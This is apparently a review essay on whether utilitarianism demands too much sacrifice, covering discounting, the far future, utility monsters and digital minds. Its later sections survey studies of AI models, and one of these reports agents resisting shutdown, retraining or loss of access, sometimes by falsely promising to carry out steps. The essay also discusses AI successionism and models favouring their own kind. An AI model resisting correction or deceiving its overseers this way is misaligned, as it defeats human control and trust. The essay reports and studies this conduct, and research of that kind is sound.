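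Dasgupta accepted the low value of *d*, because he agreed that people's welfare shouldn't count for less merely because they live later. He objected to setting *e* at 1, which gives little weight to inequality and so implies that people today should spend huge amounts on descendants who will probably be much richer. He thought the Review's conclusions depended more on these ethical choices than on any new facts about the climate. William Nordhaus, who also set *e* at 1 but started *d* at 3%, estimated the damage from a ton of carbon at about $13, compared with about $310 in the Review. When Nordhaus ran his own model with the Review's *d*, his estimate rose to about $150.

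One of several ways economists have proposed to lower the saving rate is to discount future welfare simply because it is in the future. With Nordhaus's 3% discount rate, the formula gives a saving rate of 25%. But even a small annual discount becomes enormous over long periods. Mogensen calculates that at 1% a year, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person today would matter about as much as saving 4,000 trillion people who will live 5,000 years from now.

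Dasgupta preferred to raise *e*, and later suggested a value between 2 and 4. That reduces what the present generation must sacrifice for its richer descendants, but it demands more of anyone who is rich today, because it also raises the relative value of a dollar to the poor. Suppose one person spends $36,000 a year and another spends $360 and is about to lose 1% of it, or $3.60. When *e* is 1, the richer person must give up as much as $360 a year to prevent the loss. When *e* is 2, as in Mogensen's example, she must give up about half of her spending, and when *e* is 3, about $33,500 of it. A utilitarian who raises *e* to avoid the 97.5% therefore has an even weaker answer to Ruth.

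The figure also depends on the formula's assumption that savings earn the same return however much people have already saved, as Smith (2009) explains in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*. That is hard to believe for machines and buildings, since a factory's tenth lathe adds less than its first. If returns fall in the standard way, the long-run saving rate can't exceed the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, typically about 30%. Smith put the Review's values into Nordhaus's own climate model and found that the best rate never rose above 32%, or 26% when *e* was 2. She thought rates around 30% might well be reasonable.

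Mogensen reports Dasgupta's answer, which is that "capital" includes knowledge, skills and nature as well as machines, so returns to all of it together need not fall. Mogensen adds that the savings rate could drop far below 97.5% and still be too demanding, and that James Mirrlees's 1967 attempt to make Ramsey's model more realistic still gave rates of up to 50%. Smith seems to have the stronger argument about what people owe in practice. But her calculation doesn't help a utilitarian who thinks a moral theory should give acceptable answers in any possible world. A world with constant returns is possible, and in that world utilitarianism would require people to live on a fortieth of their income.

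Mogensen favours Derek Parfit's suggestion that we stop assuming people must maximize total welfare and limit what each generation has to give up for later ones. That would mean rejecting premise 1, as Scheffler and others did when the beneficiaries were poor people alive today.

### When the beneficiaries are the far future

Mogensen doubts that the usual limits work for the far future, because it may contain so many people. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much, on average, as saving 100 million people.

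That would change what Ruth has to do as well as how much. Her $36,000 would save eight children if she spent it on bednets. If the same money lowered the chance of extinction by one part in a quadrillion, it would save ten lives on average, so act utilitarianism would require her to leave the children without nets. Mogensen thinks philosophers have therefore misunderstood what the theory requires, since they nearly always discuss gifts to the poor. He also mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's stranger suggestion that utilitarians may need an argument against giving more to the rich, because the rich earn higher returns on their wealth and so do more for long-term growth.

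Nobody can detect an effect of one part in a quadrillion, or be sure that it goes in the right direction. If Ruth's gift is nearly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the two possibilities largely cancel out. Mogensen leaves aside whether people can predict the distant future well enough for his argument to matter in practice, and a utilitarian who wants to go on buying bednets would have to argue that they can't.

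The argument doesn't rely on counting every additional happy person as a gain. On average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, by Mogensen's figures, a 1 in 8 million chance of raising the welfare of 900 billion later people by 1% is better than certainly curing a thousand people of an illness that would ruin their lives. The argument also works if creating happy people is neutral and creating miserable ones is bad, as some other philosophers think. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children in infancy after great suffering, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10^16 people would include more than 30 billion cases, and even one fewer case per million births would spare more children than there are people alive today.

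Scheffler's multiplier, M, can't easily handle numbers like these. Suppose that someone could lower the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point, but only by dying. No real choice looks like this, but it tests the rule. Refusing would be permissible only if M were more than 100 million. But an M of 100 million would also excuse the passer-by from saving the child in the pond if the rescue took more than about 16 seconds of good life from him. Under less cautious estimates, in which humanity spreads to other stars, M would have to be above 10^20. Mogensen points out that a person could then refuse a risk much smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if taking it would certainly save billions of people.

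Railton and Elizabeth Ashford argued that utilitarianism is demanding only because the world is in such a bad state. In the saving model, nobody is poorer than anyone else in the same generation and there is no emergency, yet the theory still demands a saving rate of 97.5%. It does so because saving earns a return, which is usually considered a good thing.

Murphy's principle does no better. He wanted to protect people from having to do more because others do less, but a generation's savings do the most good when later generations also save. If the next generation were going to spend everything, there would be little point in leaving it so much. The demand to save is therefore greatest when everyone complies. The principle also doesn't excuse us from making up for earlier generations that saved too little. Murphy's limit depends only on what people will do from now on, because his reason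 for it was that other people can still do their own duty, which is not true of the dead.

Sobel's argument about Sally, who could complain that a theory that lets Joe keep his kidney is very hard on her, changes when we consider future people. Mogensen thinks most of them have no such complaint. Any large change to the long-term future also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. If Ruth's generation saves little, the people in the resulting poorer future would not have existed in the richer one, so it is odd to say that she has made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Meanwhile, today's poor lose the help that utilitarians send to the future instead. Mogensen concludes that utilitarianism is more demanding than its rivals even when we count the losses a theory merely allows, and he finds it less plausible as a result.

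This is a good reply to Sobel, with two limits. Future people whose lives aren't worth living do have a complaint. And the reply works only if utilitarianism directs Ruth's money away from people alive now, so anyone who doubts that we can steer the far future still has to answer Sally.

### The utility monster

Someone can also gain more than Ruth loses because they are better at turning resources into welfare. Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain far more welfare from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Everyone else would have to give up their food, their homes and finally the means to stay alive, because B would always be greater than C.

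In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit replied that the example has little force because nobody can form even a dim idea of what the monster's life would be like. A small part of what the monster takes would relieve the misery of billions of people, so the theory would let it keep everything only if its life were millions of times as good as the best life we know of.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each doubling of income gives a monster a million times as much welfare as it gives a human. In a world of 8 billion humans, total welfare is greatest when the monster has about 0.0125% of all income and the humans share the rest equally, because extra income does the monster less good as it gets richer. To get half of all income, it would have to be 8 billion times as responsive as a human. Nozick avoided this by stipulating that the monster always gains more than others lose, however much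 it already has, and this is the part that is hard to picture.

Still, someone who starts out badly off may gain a great deal from a change, so a monster needn't have a wonderful life. Even ordinary differences between people can make an unequal split maximize total welfare. Suppose half of a population lives for 60 years and the other half for 84, and they share a fixed amount of wealth averaging $720,000 per person. If everyone gets the same welfare from a year at a given level of spending, total welfare is greatest when $10,000 is spent on each year of life. The long-lived then get $840,000 each and the short-lived $600,000, so people who already have the misfortune of dying early receive only 83% of an equal share.

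Few people would call the long-lived utility monsters for this reason. With groups of equal size, they would have to live 19 times as long as the others, or 1,140 years, before the others were left with a tenth of an equal share. But the reasoning is the same whether they live to 84 or 1,140, and someone who shares Nozick's view that no one should lose out merely because another person would gain more can object to it at 84. A utilitarian will probably answer that a longer life takes more resources to support, which seems a fair reply when the difference is 24 years.

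Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, questions the assumption that each further year of life is worth as much as the last. Few people would swap a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of either a hundred more or immediate death. He suggests this is because most of us can complete our main projects in a normal lifespan, and the years after that are a bonus. If so, even a very long happy life can't make someone a utility monster.

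There is no similar limit on suffering, so Chappell reverses the example. His monster can't die, has lived for an immense time and is in constant agony. Some unowned resources become available, and any amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks it is very plausible that the monster should get all of them. If so, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's combined, which was supposed to be the absurd part of Nozick's case.

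He gives two explanations of why people react so differently to the two monsters. Perhaps they can't imagine Nozick's monster and instead picture a happy being becoming a little happier. They would be right that sacrificing everyone for that being is terrible, but a utilitarian would agree. Or perhaps they think benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. Parfit used the same idea to explain why Jones, in pain in the transmitter room, comes before the football viewers. Utilitarians already have replies to that view, so Nozick's example would pose no new problem for them.

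Someone could still prefer to spread benefits widely. Suppose the monster is at −220, nine people are at −200, and there are ten resources to hand out, each of which would raise the monster by 2 points or anyone else by 1. Giving the monster all ten resources would bring everyone to −200. Some people would rather give one resource to each, which would leave the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell thinks it would be unfair to treat those in greater need the same as people who are already better off.

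All this concerns resources that nobody owns. Chappell also defends the utilitarian answer when people would have to give up what they already have, or even their lives, to relieve the monster, though he admits that it is much less obviously right there. He argues that the monster's agony is just as bad when someone else owns the resources, and he suspects critics of favouring those who start with more. He may be right. But critics of self-sacrifice claim that a person may refuse to die to relieve the monster's suffering, not that the suffering counts for little, and Chappell's example doesn't weaken their claim.

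### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people may build something close to Nozick's utility monster. They consider conscious computer programs whose interests matter morally. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary" because they consider "monster" insulting.

Parfit noticed that utilitarianism could require the same sacrifices for a huge population as for a single utility monster, and a huge population is easy to imagine. Digital minds would make such a population easy to create, because software is quick to copy. A human takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, while a copy of an adult digital mind would be ready at once, and the number of minds could grow until hardware ran out. Each would also cost little to maintain, since it would need no food, housing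 or medicine.

Computer chips work millions of times faster than human nerve cells, so a single digital mind might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, though this would take more hardware. Its designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that wear out human pleasures, and they might also make its pleasures more intense. They wouldn't have to make pain stronger than pleasure, as it seems to be in humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans have this imbalance because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal could improve those chances as much.

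The argument doesn't depend on one theory of welfare. If welfare is getting what one wants, designers could build minds with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars. Even if a theory excludes silly wants, digital minds could also have friendship, knowledge and achievement, perhaps more than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might gain more welfare than humans. Any one of them might fail, but they think it fairly safe to expect that at least one will work.

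Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The cost to the human, C, is a twelfth of a good year, and the benefit to the digital minds, B, is ten good years, so B is 120 times C. Scheffler's rule would let the human keep the energy only if M is at least 120, so an M of 10 would not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, if everyone complied, we ought to give such beings everything and "let humanity perish" once humans were of no further use to them.

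Shulman and Bostrom show that the difficulty remains even under most other moral views, which let people keep what is theirs, because a modern state also distributes money on principles that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because machines have taken the jobs. If digital minds have an equal claim and can multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government pays by need instead, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Voting rights raise the same problem, since humans would soon be a tiny minority.

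They then compare three ways of dividing resources.

| Policy | Humans get | Digital minds get | Value for a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far below the best | The best |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best | The worst |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

Policy C looks good to both sides because digital minds would make the world vastly richer. If the economy became a billion times as large as today's, 0.01% of it would still be 100,000 times everything humans have now. The "over 90%" figure depends on human welfare more or less levelling off at great wealth. If each doubling of income always added the same amount of welfare, humans would gain about 17 doublings under policy C and 30 under policy A, so policy C would give them only a little over half of the possible gain. Levelling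 off seems more likely, because it is hard to see how a thirtieth doubling would improve a person's life as much as the first.

An act utilitarian must favor policy B over policy C, because premise 1 requires the best outcome and policy B is better. The difference is large in absolute terms, since 0.01% of a future with room for 10^16 good lives is a trillion lives. Shulman and Bostrom recommend policy C without claiming that utilitarianism requires it. They see it as a hedge against being wrong about ethics, and as a compromise that people with different views could accept before anyone knows who will have the power to decide.

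The bargain may be hard to keep, because once the digital minds exist, every argument for handing over the last 0.01% still applies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest building most of them to support the arrangement, and ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's wishes so that it consents. They think this may be less objectionable than doing the same to a child, since a programmer has to give a machine some set of preferences, with no natural default to follow. They also think humans could fairly limit how fast digital minds reproduce, just as governments would surely restrict human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

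Another way to avoid such sacrifices is not to build super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would override their own. Someone who thinks we should make people happy, but have no reason to create happy people, can agree, since a being that is never created misses nothing. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to slow climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Most people who dislike the idea of serving digital minds wouldn't want to accept that conclusion.

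### Whether humanity should make way

If digital minds could have much better lives than humans, the best future may seem to be one without humans. Derek Shiller's 2017 paper "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" defends this conclusion. He begins from a modest principle, much like Singer's, that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. We may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose. If so, he argues, we should arrange for our species to end so that the planet's resources can support beings with better lives.

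Because of its condition about losses, the principle can't recommend killing people who are alive, which would be an enormous loss to them. It applies more naturally to who should live after us, where the loss to present people is that they would have no descendants. Many people would consider that a very large loss, even if it shortened nobody's life.

Dan Hendrycks, who proposed eigenism, thinks ideas like this have become dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he charges that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about a universe of blissful machines. He doesn't claim that they want humans to die out, and allows that perhaps none would endorse it. He worries about choices in which nobody can guarantee both human survival and an enormous amount of future welfare. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge.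 A utilitarian who thought this would lock in a much worse future might be tempted to release a system that could take control, even at some risk of human extinction.

He regards the offer of 0.01% in policy C as evidence of utilitarians' priorities. He thinks that if they had to choose between humans and AI systems, they would almost certainly choose the AI systems. That may be true of someone who accepts everything the simple theory implies, but it is a harsh reading of Shulman and Bostrom, who warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity and offer their compromise to prevent it.

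Hendrycks distinguishes the utilitarians from accelerationists, who want intelligence to spread because they see this as the natural direction of evolution. Both can be successionists, people who think AI should replace humanity. He quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These figures are one researcher's impressions. Hendrycks's other evidence is mostly that many influential employees have ties to effective altruism. Those ties show that they care about doing good on a large scale, but are weak evidence of what they would risk to do it.

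Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label for a different reason. Many people who reject AI successionism still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, as long as these are transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines. On this view, asking only whether someone wants AI to replace us misses this large group, who also want our species replaced.

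The simplest utilitarian reply is that people alive today count. There are about 8 billion of them, and if each has 40 good years left, killing them would destroy 320 billion good years. But a total utilitarian also counts the 10^16 lives that the future might hold, and 8 billion is less than a millionth of that. The value of present lives therefore can't settle the question unless benefits to people who already exist get extra weight.

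The second reply is that AI systems may have no welfare. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum thread about Hendrycks's essay, says that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing or have lives that are bad for them. Hendrycks himself says there is no conclusive proof that they feel anything. A universe full of machines that feel nothing would have no value to a utilitarian.

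Doubt about whether AI systems can feel isn't enough by itself to avoid this conclusion. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that they can, but that if they can, a future full of them would contain a million times as much welfare as a human one. The expected welfare of replacing humanity is then 10,000 times that of keeping it. Anyone who maximizes expected welfare and accepts those figures should choose replacement, even though they think it will probably be a catastrophe.

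A better reply is that nobody needs to choose between the two futures. Under policy C, humans survive and the digital minds still get 99.99% of everything. Replacing humans could add at most 0.01% to the total, so it is a mistake if keeping them would improve the odds of a good future by even one part in ten thousand. It probably would, because humans could check whether the machines feel anything and change course if the machines' lives were going badly. Another commenter on the thread says that an AI system that escapes its makers' control will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, which needn't include anyone's welfare. Someone else answers that it might pursue its own welfare, and do so very well.

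This reply depends on humans being a good influence, which some people doubt. Hendrycks mentions the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right. If he is right, the utilitarian case for keeping humans in charge is weaker, though humans could still keep the 0.01%.

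A commenter in the thread also complains that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and points out that it also led to a conclusion slave owners disliked. This is a fair warning about rejecting a theory because of its conclusions, and Hendrycks does spend little time on why impartiality fails. But slave owners were defending their power over other people, while someone who objects to extinction doesn't want to be killed or see her species end. That seems a better reason to doubt a theory, even if a utilitarian doesn't have to accept it.

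Godwin asked the chambermaid to give up her own life, but an engineer who released a system that ended humanity would be giving up everyone else's. A permission to favour oneself doesn't forbid that. Scheffler's theory would allow it if the result were the best available, just as it lets the bystander turn the trolley onto the worker. To forbid the engineer's act even if the machines really would be happier, a theory needs a constraint against killing. An act utilitarian has no such constraint, and can say only that someone convinced that everyone should die is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

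## How AI systems weigh sacrifice

People can now ask a chatbot Ruth's question. Companies also run AI agents, language models that act through software tools, and sometimes shut them down or take away their computing power because someone else needs it. Most experiments test either what a model says people owe or what it does when it could lose something itself, but not both.

### What models say people owe

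In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues gave the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. A model's rating can depend on how the question lists the options, so they averaged over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They gave each model each statement ten times per version. Five of the 30 averages were too unstable to use. The table compares seven of the models with the 282 people in Kahane and colleagues' smaller sample.

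| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| 282 people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

On impartial beneficence, ten models scored clearly higher than the people and two clearly lower. On instrumental harm, nine scored clearly lower and one higher. Most models therefore answered more like people who have given a kidney to a stranger than like utilitarians. These models favoured helping everyone equally but rejected harming innocent people to do it.

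It was mostly the small models that endorsed heavy duties to strangers. GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as the human participants, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored below them. Like the human averages, these scores combine answers to different questions. A model also has no legs, so when it agrees with the statement about giving up a leg, its answer applies only to other people.

Newer studies mostly use trolley cases, which concern harming others more than giving something up. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on several dilemmas. Seven of the eight would divert the trolley, but only Gemini would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, so most of the models gave the answers most people give. Mistral's model declined to choose in either case.

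An AI system's answers about sacrifice can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem in four ways. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to safety training, which makes the model hedge or refuse when someone seems to want advice. Nine days earlier, the same "Should I" question had produced a figure of 30%. A chatbot might likewise tell Ruth that people ought to give most of their money away, then avoid the question when she asks whether she should.

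Models also answer differently in groups. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate harmful acts that would benefit more people than they hurt, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of the same model. When the act meant harming someone directly, all six models found it more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Averaged over the models, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by a factor of about 1.8. Ratings showed no clear change when the harm was indirect.

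Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many, apparently because discussion makes them pay more attention to outcomes. The models seemed either to care less about breaking moral rules or to become more impartial between strangers and people they knew. None of the models in these discussions would have been harmed, so the result shows only that agents in a group may approve a sacrifice by somebody else when each would have resisted it alone.

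### What models do when they stand to lose

Neuman and colleagues came closer to the second question with a scenario in which a lifeboat can save only eight of its nine occupants. Claude and Gemini offered to sacrifice themselves, while Grok assumed that it would keep its place. The researchers nevertheless recorded Claude as leaving behind an able-bodied sailor and Gemini as leaving behind an artist. The models risked nothing by offering, since there was no boat, and they may have been playing the part of a decent passenger. Games about sharing money have the same problem, because a model cannot spend what it keeps. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with no instructions about its character gave the other player 46.4% of the money on average.

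Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, studied what agents do rather than what they offer to do. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement, and the agent has tools to carry it out. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report errors in its own dose checks, and reporting them will get it deactivated. The researchers counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent tried to stop, delay or undo a decision to switch off, replace, limit or retrain it, even if it gave an unselfish reason.

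Across 6,944 episodes with 15 models, AI agents acted to preserve themselves 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the step the person needed never happened. In 35%, the agent misled the person by promising to take the step and never doing it. Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), more often than when asked to accept shutdown.

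The size of the loss made a difference, as it does in most people's judgements about sacrifice. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction. But they gave their own fate as the reason in only 37% of cases of self-preservation, while citing the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. A utilitarian might approve of saving the notes. The 26.4% is therefore not a measure of selfishness, although an agent that hides what it is doing is a problem whatever its reason.

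Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested a case closer to those philosophers discuss. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. In the worst version, the lake can eventually supply only 28 a round, enough for four agents. The agents can pass laws by majority vote, including laws that remove a member. They often proposed removing someone but nearly always voted against it when the ballot named who would go.

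Rehm then gave eight models a fixed ballot on a law that would remove one agent, sometimes the voter itself, and varied a single sentence at the end of the prompt. With no extra sentence, models accepted their own removal on 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful and on 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. Under scarcity, a sentence about duty to the community raised the figure to 91%, and one about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%. These sentences made little difference when fish were plentiful.

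The models were therefore sensitive to B, since leaving a full lake saves nobody. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the sentence about duty made them about 36 percentage points more willing to be removed, but only 6 points more willing to remove another agent. People similarly approve more of sacrificing themselves than of sacrificing a stranger. But one sentence can move the models' willingness to be removed from 2.5% to 91%, so it hardly reflects a settled view about what one owes and depends largely on how the prompt is written.

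Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models give things up for one another. In one of their seven settings, an agent has just enough room on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives way. Grok 4.3 gave way most often, followed by GPT-5.5. Across all the settings, which also measured behavior such as comforting another agent after abuse, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as if it cared about the other's welfare 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models.

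Claude was more generous to agents labelled as Claude. When agents competed for resources, it shared them 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent that the researchers had labelled as Claude, and 15% of the time with a Claude agent labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually justified sharing with supposed relatives as efficient. Cassel and colleagues stress that they can't show that concern for another model's welfare caused any of this, since a model might help out of habit or because it assumes the two share a goal. They also cite a 2026 incident in which agents gave up their own task scores to help others.

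### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and none of those discussed here adopts utilitarianism. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Anthropic's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, gives the aim as "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can act well under moral uncertainty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the constitution as virtue ethics and thinks that a wise choice. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes the constitution's line that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving".

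Under the constitution, Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing the argument seems. This makes the reductio a general rule, so a model that followed it would not act on Godwin's conclusion about the chambermaid merely because it could find no false premise. Singer would object that the rule also protects common opinion when common opinion is mistaken. Anthropic can reply that the rule applies mainly to what Claude does, and that Claude may still discuss the argument and think it is good.

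On shutdown, the constitution's first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including Anthropic's decisions to shut it down or retrain it. Claude may disagree openly but may not resist by deceit or sabotage. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the formal framework for its models' behaviour. OpenAI likewise does not let its assistant adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals.

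These rules apply whether or not B is greater than C. An agent that accepted shutdown only when B was greater would resist whenever it calculated otherwise, and the people shutting it down may be doing so because they no longer trust its calculations. The rules therefore work more like a constraint than a duty of beneficence. Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them, though. Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 61% of episodes with Claude Haiku 5.5, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, had one of the lowest rates. Haiku's figure depends partly on how self-preservation is defined, because in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable.

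Anthropic and OpenAI both set rules for users at risk that do not allow weighing one life against others. Anthropic wants Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information whenever a life is in danger, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. OpenAI tells its models not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to offer support and direct people to help.

### Whether an AI agent may refuse

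Most defences of a person's right to refuse a sacrifice begin with what she would lose. If an AI system has no welfare, it loses nothing. Scheffler's rule lets an agent give extra weight to its own losses, but a loss of zero stays zero however heavily it is weighted, so the rule would not permit the system to put itself first. By Overvold's conditions, the system could not make a sacrifice at all, because no alternative would be better for it.

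Nobody knows whether current AI systems have welfare. Cassel and colleagues cite researchers who think consciousness probably requires a living organism and others who think near-future systems might have it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic says Claude may have some kind of consciousness or moral status.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has welfare, and that if it does, it would lose the equivalent of 40 good years by being deleted. Its expected loss is 0.4 of a good year, so an act utilitarian would delete it to give a sick child one more year. With an M of 10, the agent could refuse when others stood to gain four years or less, but it would still have to accept deletion to save a child's life. With an M of 1,500, which lets Ruth live on $40,000, the agent could refuse even if twelve children with 50 good years ahead of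 them would die. Few people who want Ruth to keep her savings would accept that. Either something other than the multiplier protects Ruth, or people are entitled to the multiplier for a reason that doesn't apply to a machine with a small chance of having welfare.

The loss is even harder to measure when an AI system runs as many copies. If a company stops one of a thousand copies and keeps the underlying model, the only thing lost is what that copy had learned since it started. A person who dies leaves behind nothing comparable to the model. The complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons is also weaker if the thousand copies are really one individual, because a loss to one copy for the sake of the rest is then more like Ana paying for her own dental treatment than like her gift to the clinic. Cassel and colleagues suggest that agents may sometimes help one another because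 they treat the whole group as themselves. Eigenism, which Hendrycks first devised for systems that copy themselves, makes this a matter of degree.

Even self-interested copies could have reason to accept such losses in advance. Suppose ten agents can choose one of themselves by lot to run a test that costs the tester 1 point and earns each of the others half a point. Before the draw, each expects to gain 0.35 points, so all ten should agree to the scheme. The chosen agent might then just be keeping a bargain when it makes its sacrifice. But once chosen, a self-interested agent gains nothing by running the test unless something binds it to the agreement. And two copies that have spent a week on different tasks no longer have the same memories or plans, so it is less clear that one's gain makes up for the other's loss.

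Williams's defence may fit an AI better because it begins with convictions rather than welfare. He thought George could refuse to work on weapons because of his convictions, whether or not the job would make him worse off. Developers want their models to have convictions of a sort, and to refuse some requests because of them. But George only turned the job down, without breaking into the laboratory or lying to the older chemist. His integrity is therefore a much better defence of an agent that declines to do something it thinks wrong than of one that secretly cancels its own shutdown.

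When an AI agent makes a sacrifice, the resources it gives up may be someone else's. If it gives its place in a queue to another agent, its own jobs may be late, and the person who wanted them done bears much of the loss. That is closer to lending a friend someone else's money than to Ana's gift. An act utilitarian would accept this if it increased total well-being, but most people would expect the agent to ask first.

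An AI agent today therefore has a weak claim to the options that protect Ruth and the soldier. The claim would be stronger if there were good evidence that it had a life that could go well or badly. Its makers would then be partly responsible for how much it could lose, because they shape what it wants. A system with no wish to continue would lose little by stopping, at least if welfare is getting what one wants. Such a system would uncomfortably resemble Wolf's Loving Saint, who also gave everything up cheerfully, and some people will find it troubling to build a being that loses nothing through sacrifice because it was designed that way. But a being built to dread deletion would be worse off and harder to turn off safely.

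### Whether an AI should tell a person to make a sacrifice

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how much of her pay she ought to give away. One reason to answer frankly is honesty. If act utilitarianism is true, she ought to live on far less than she does, and a chatbot that hides the argument because she may not like it treats her as unable to judge it. Children's lives are also at stake. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that appeals written by language models can be better than human-written ones at getting people to donate in an experiment, though badly matched personal details might backfire. If a million users each gave $45 more a year to a charity that saves a child's life for $4,500, 10,000 more children would live each year.

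The same power to persuade is a reason for caution. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some talked to a utilitarian version and the others to one that reasoned from moral rules. Each group moved towards its chatbot's view, and the shift was still there two weeks later. The dilemmas were not about giving up one's own money or life, so people might not change their behaviour as readily. But because the chatbots persuaded people of two opposed theories, their success is no evidence for either. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions could make thousands of people more or less inclined to sacrifice themselves without having a better argument.

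Himmelreich worries about users who defer to a model that gives utilitarian answers by default rather than by attending to the case. A model's explanation about lives saved may also not reflect the reasoning that led to its advice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used more than 600 trolley problems and found that models relied more on duties when reasoning before a choice, and more on outcomes when explaining a choice they had already made. Models can also misapply a theory they are told to use. In *MoReBench* (2025), models told to reason as act utilitarians scored 64.8% on average against rubrics for that theory.

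Another objection is that a machine with nothing to lose shouldn't tell people what to give up, but this doesn't make the machine's arguments invalid, just as a rich philosopher's failure to donate doesn't make Singer's argument invalid. However, a chatbot can't know from experience what it is like to live on $20,000, so it should estimate C carefully.

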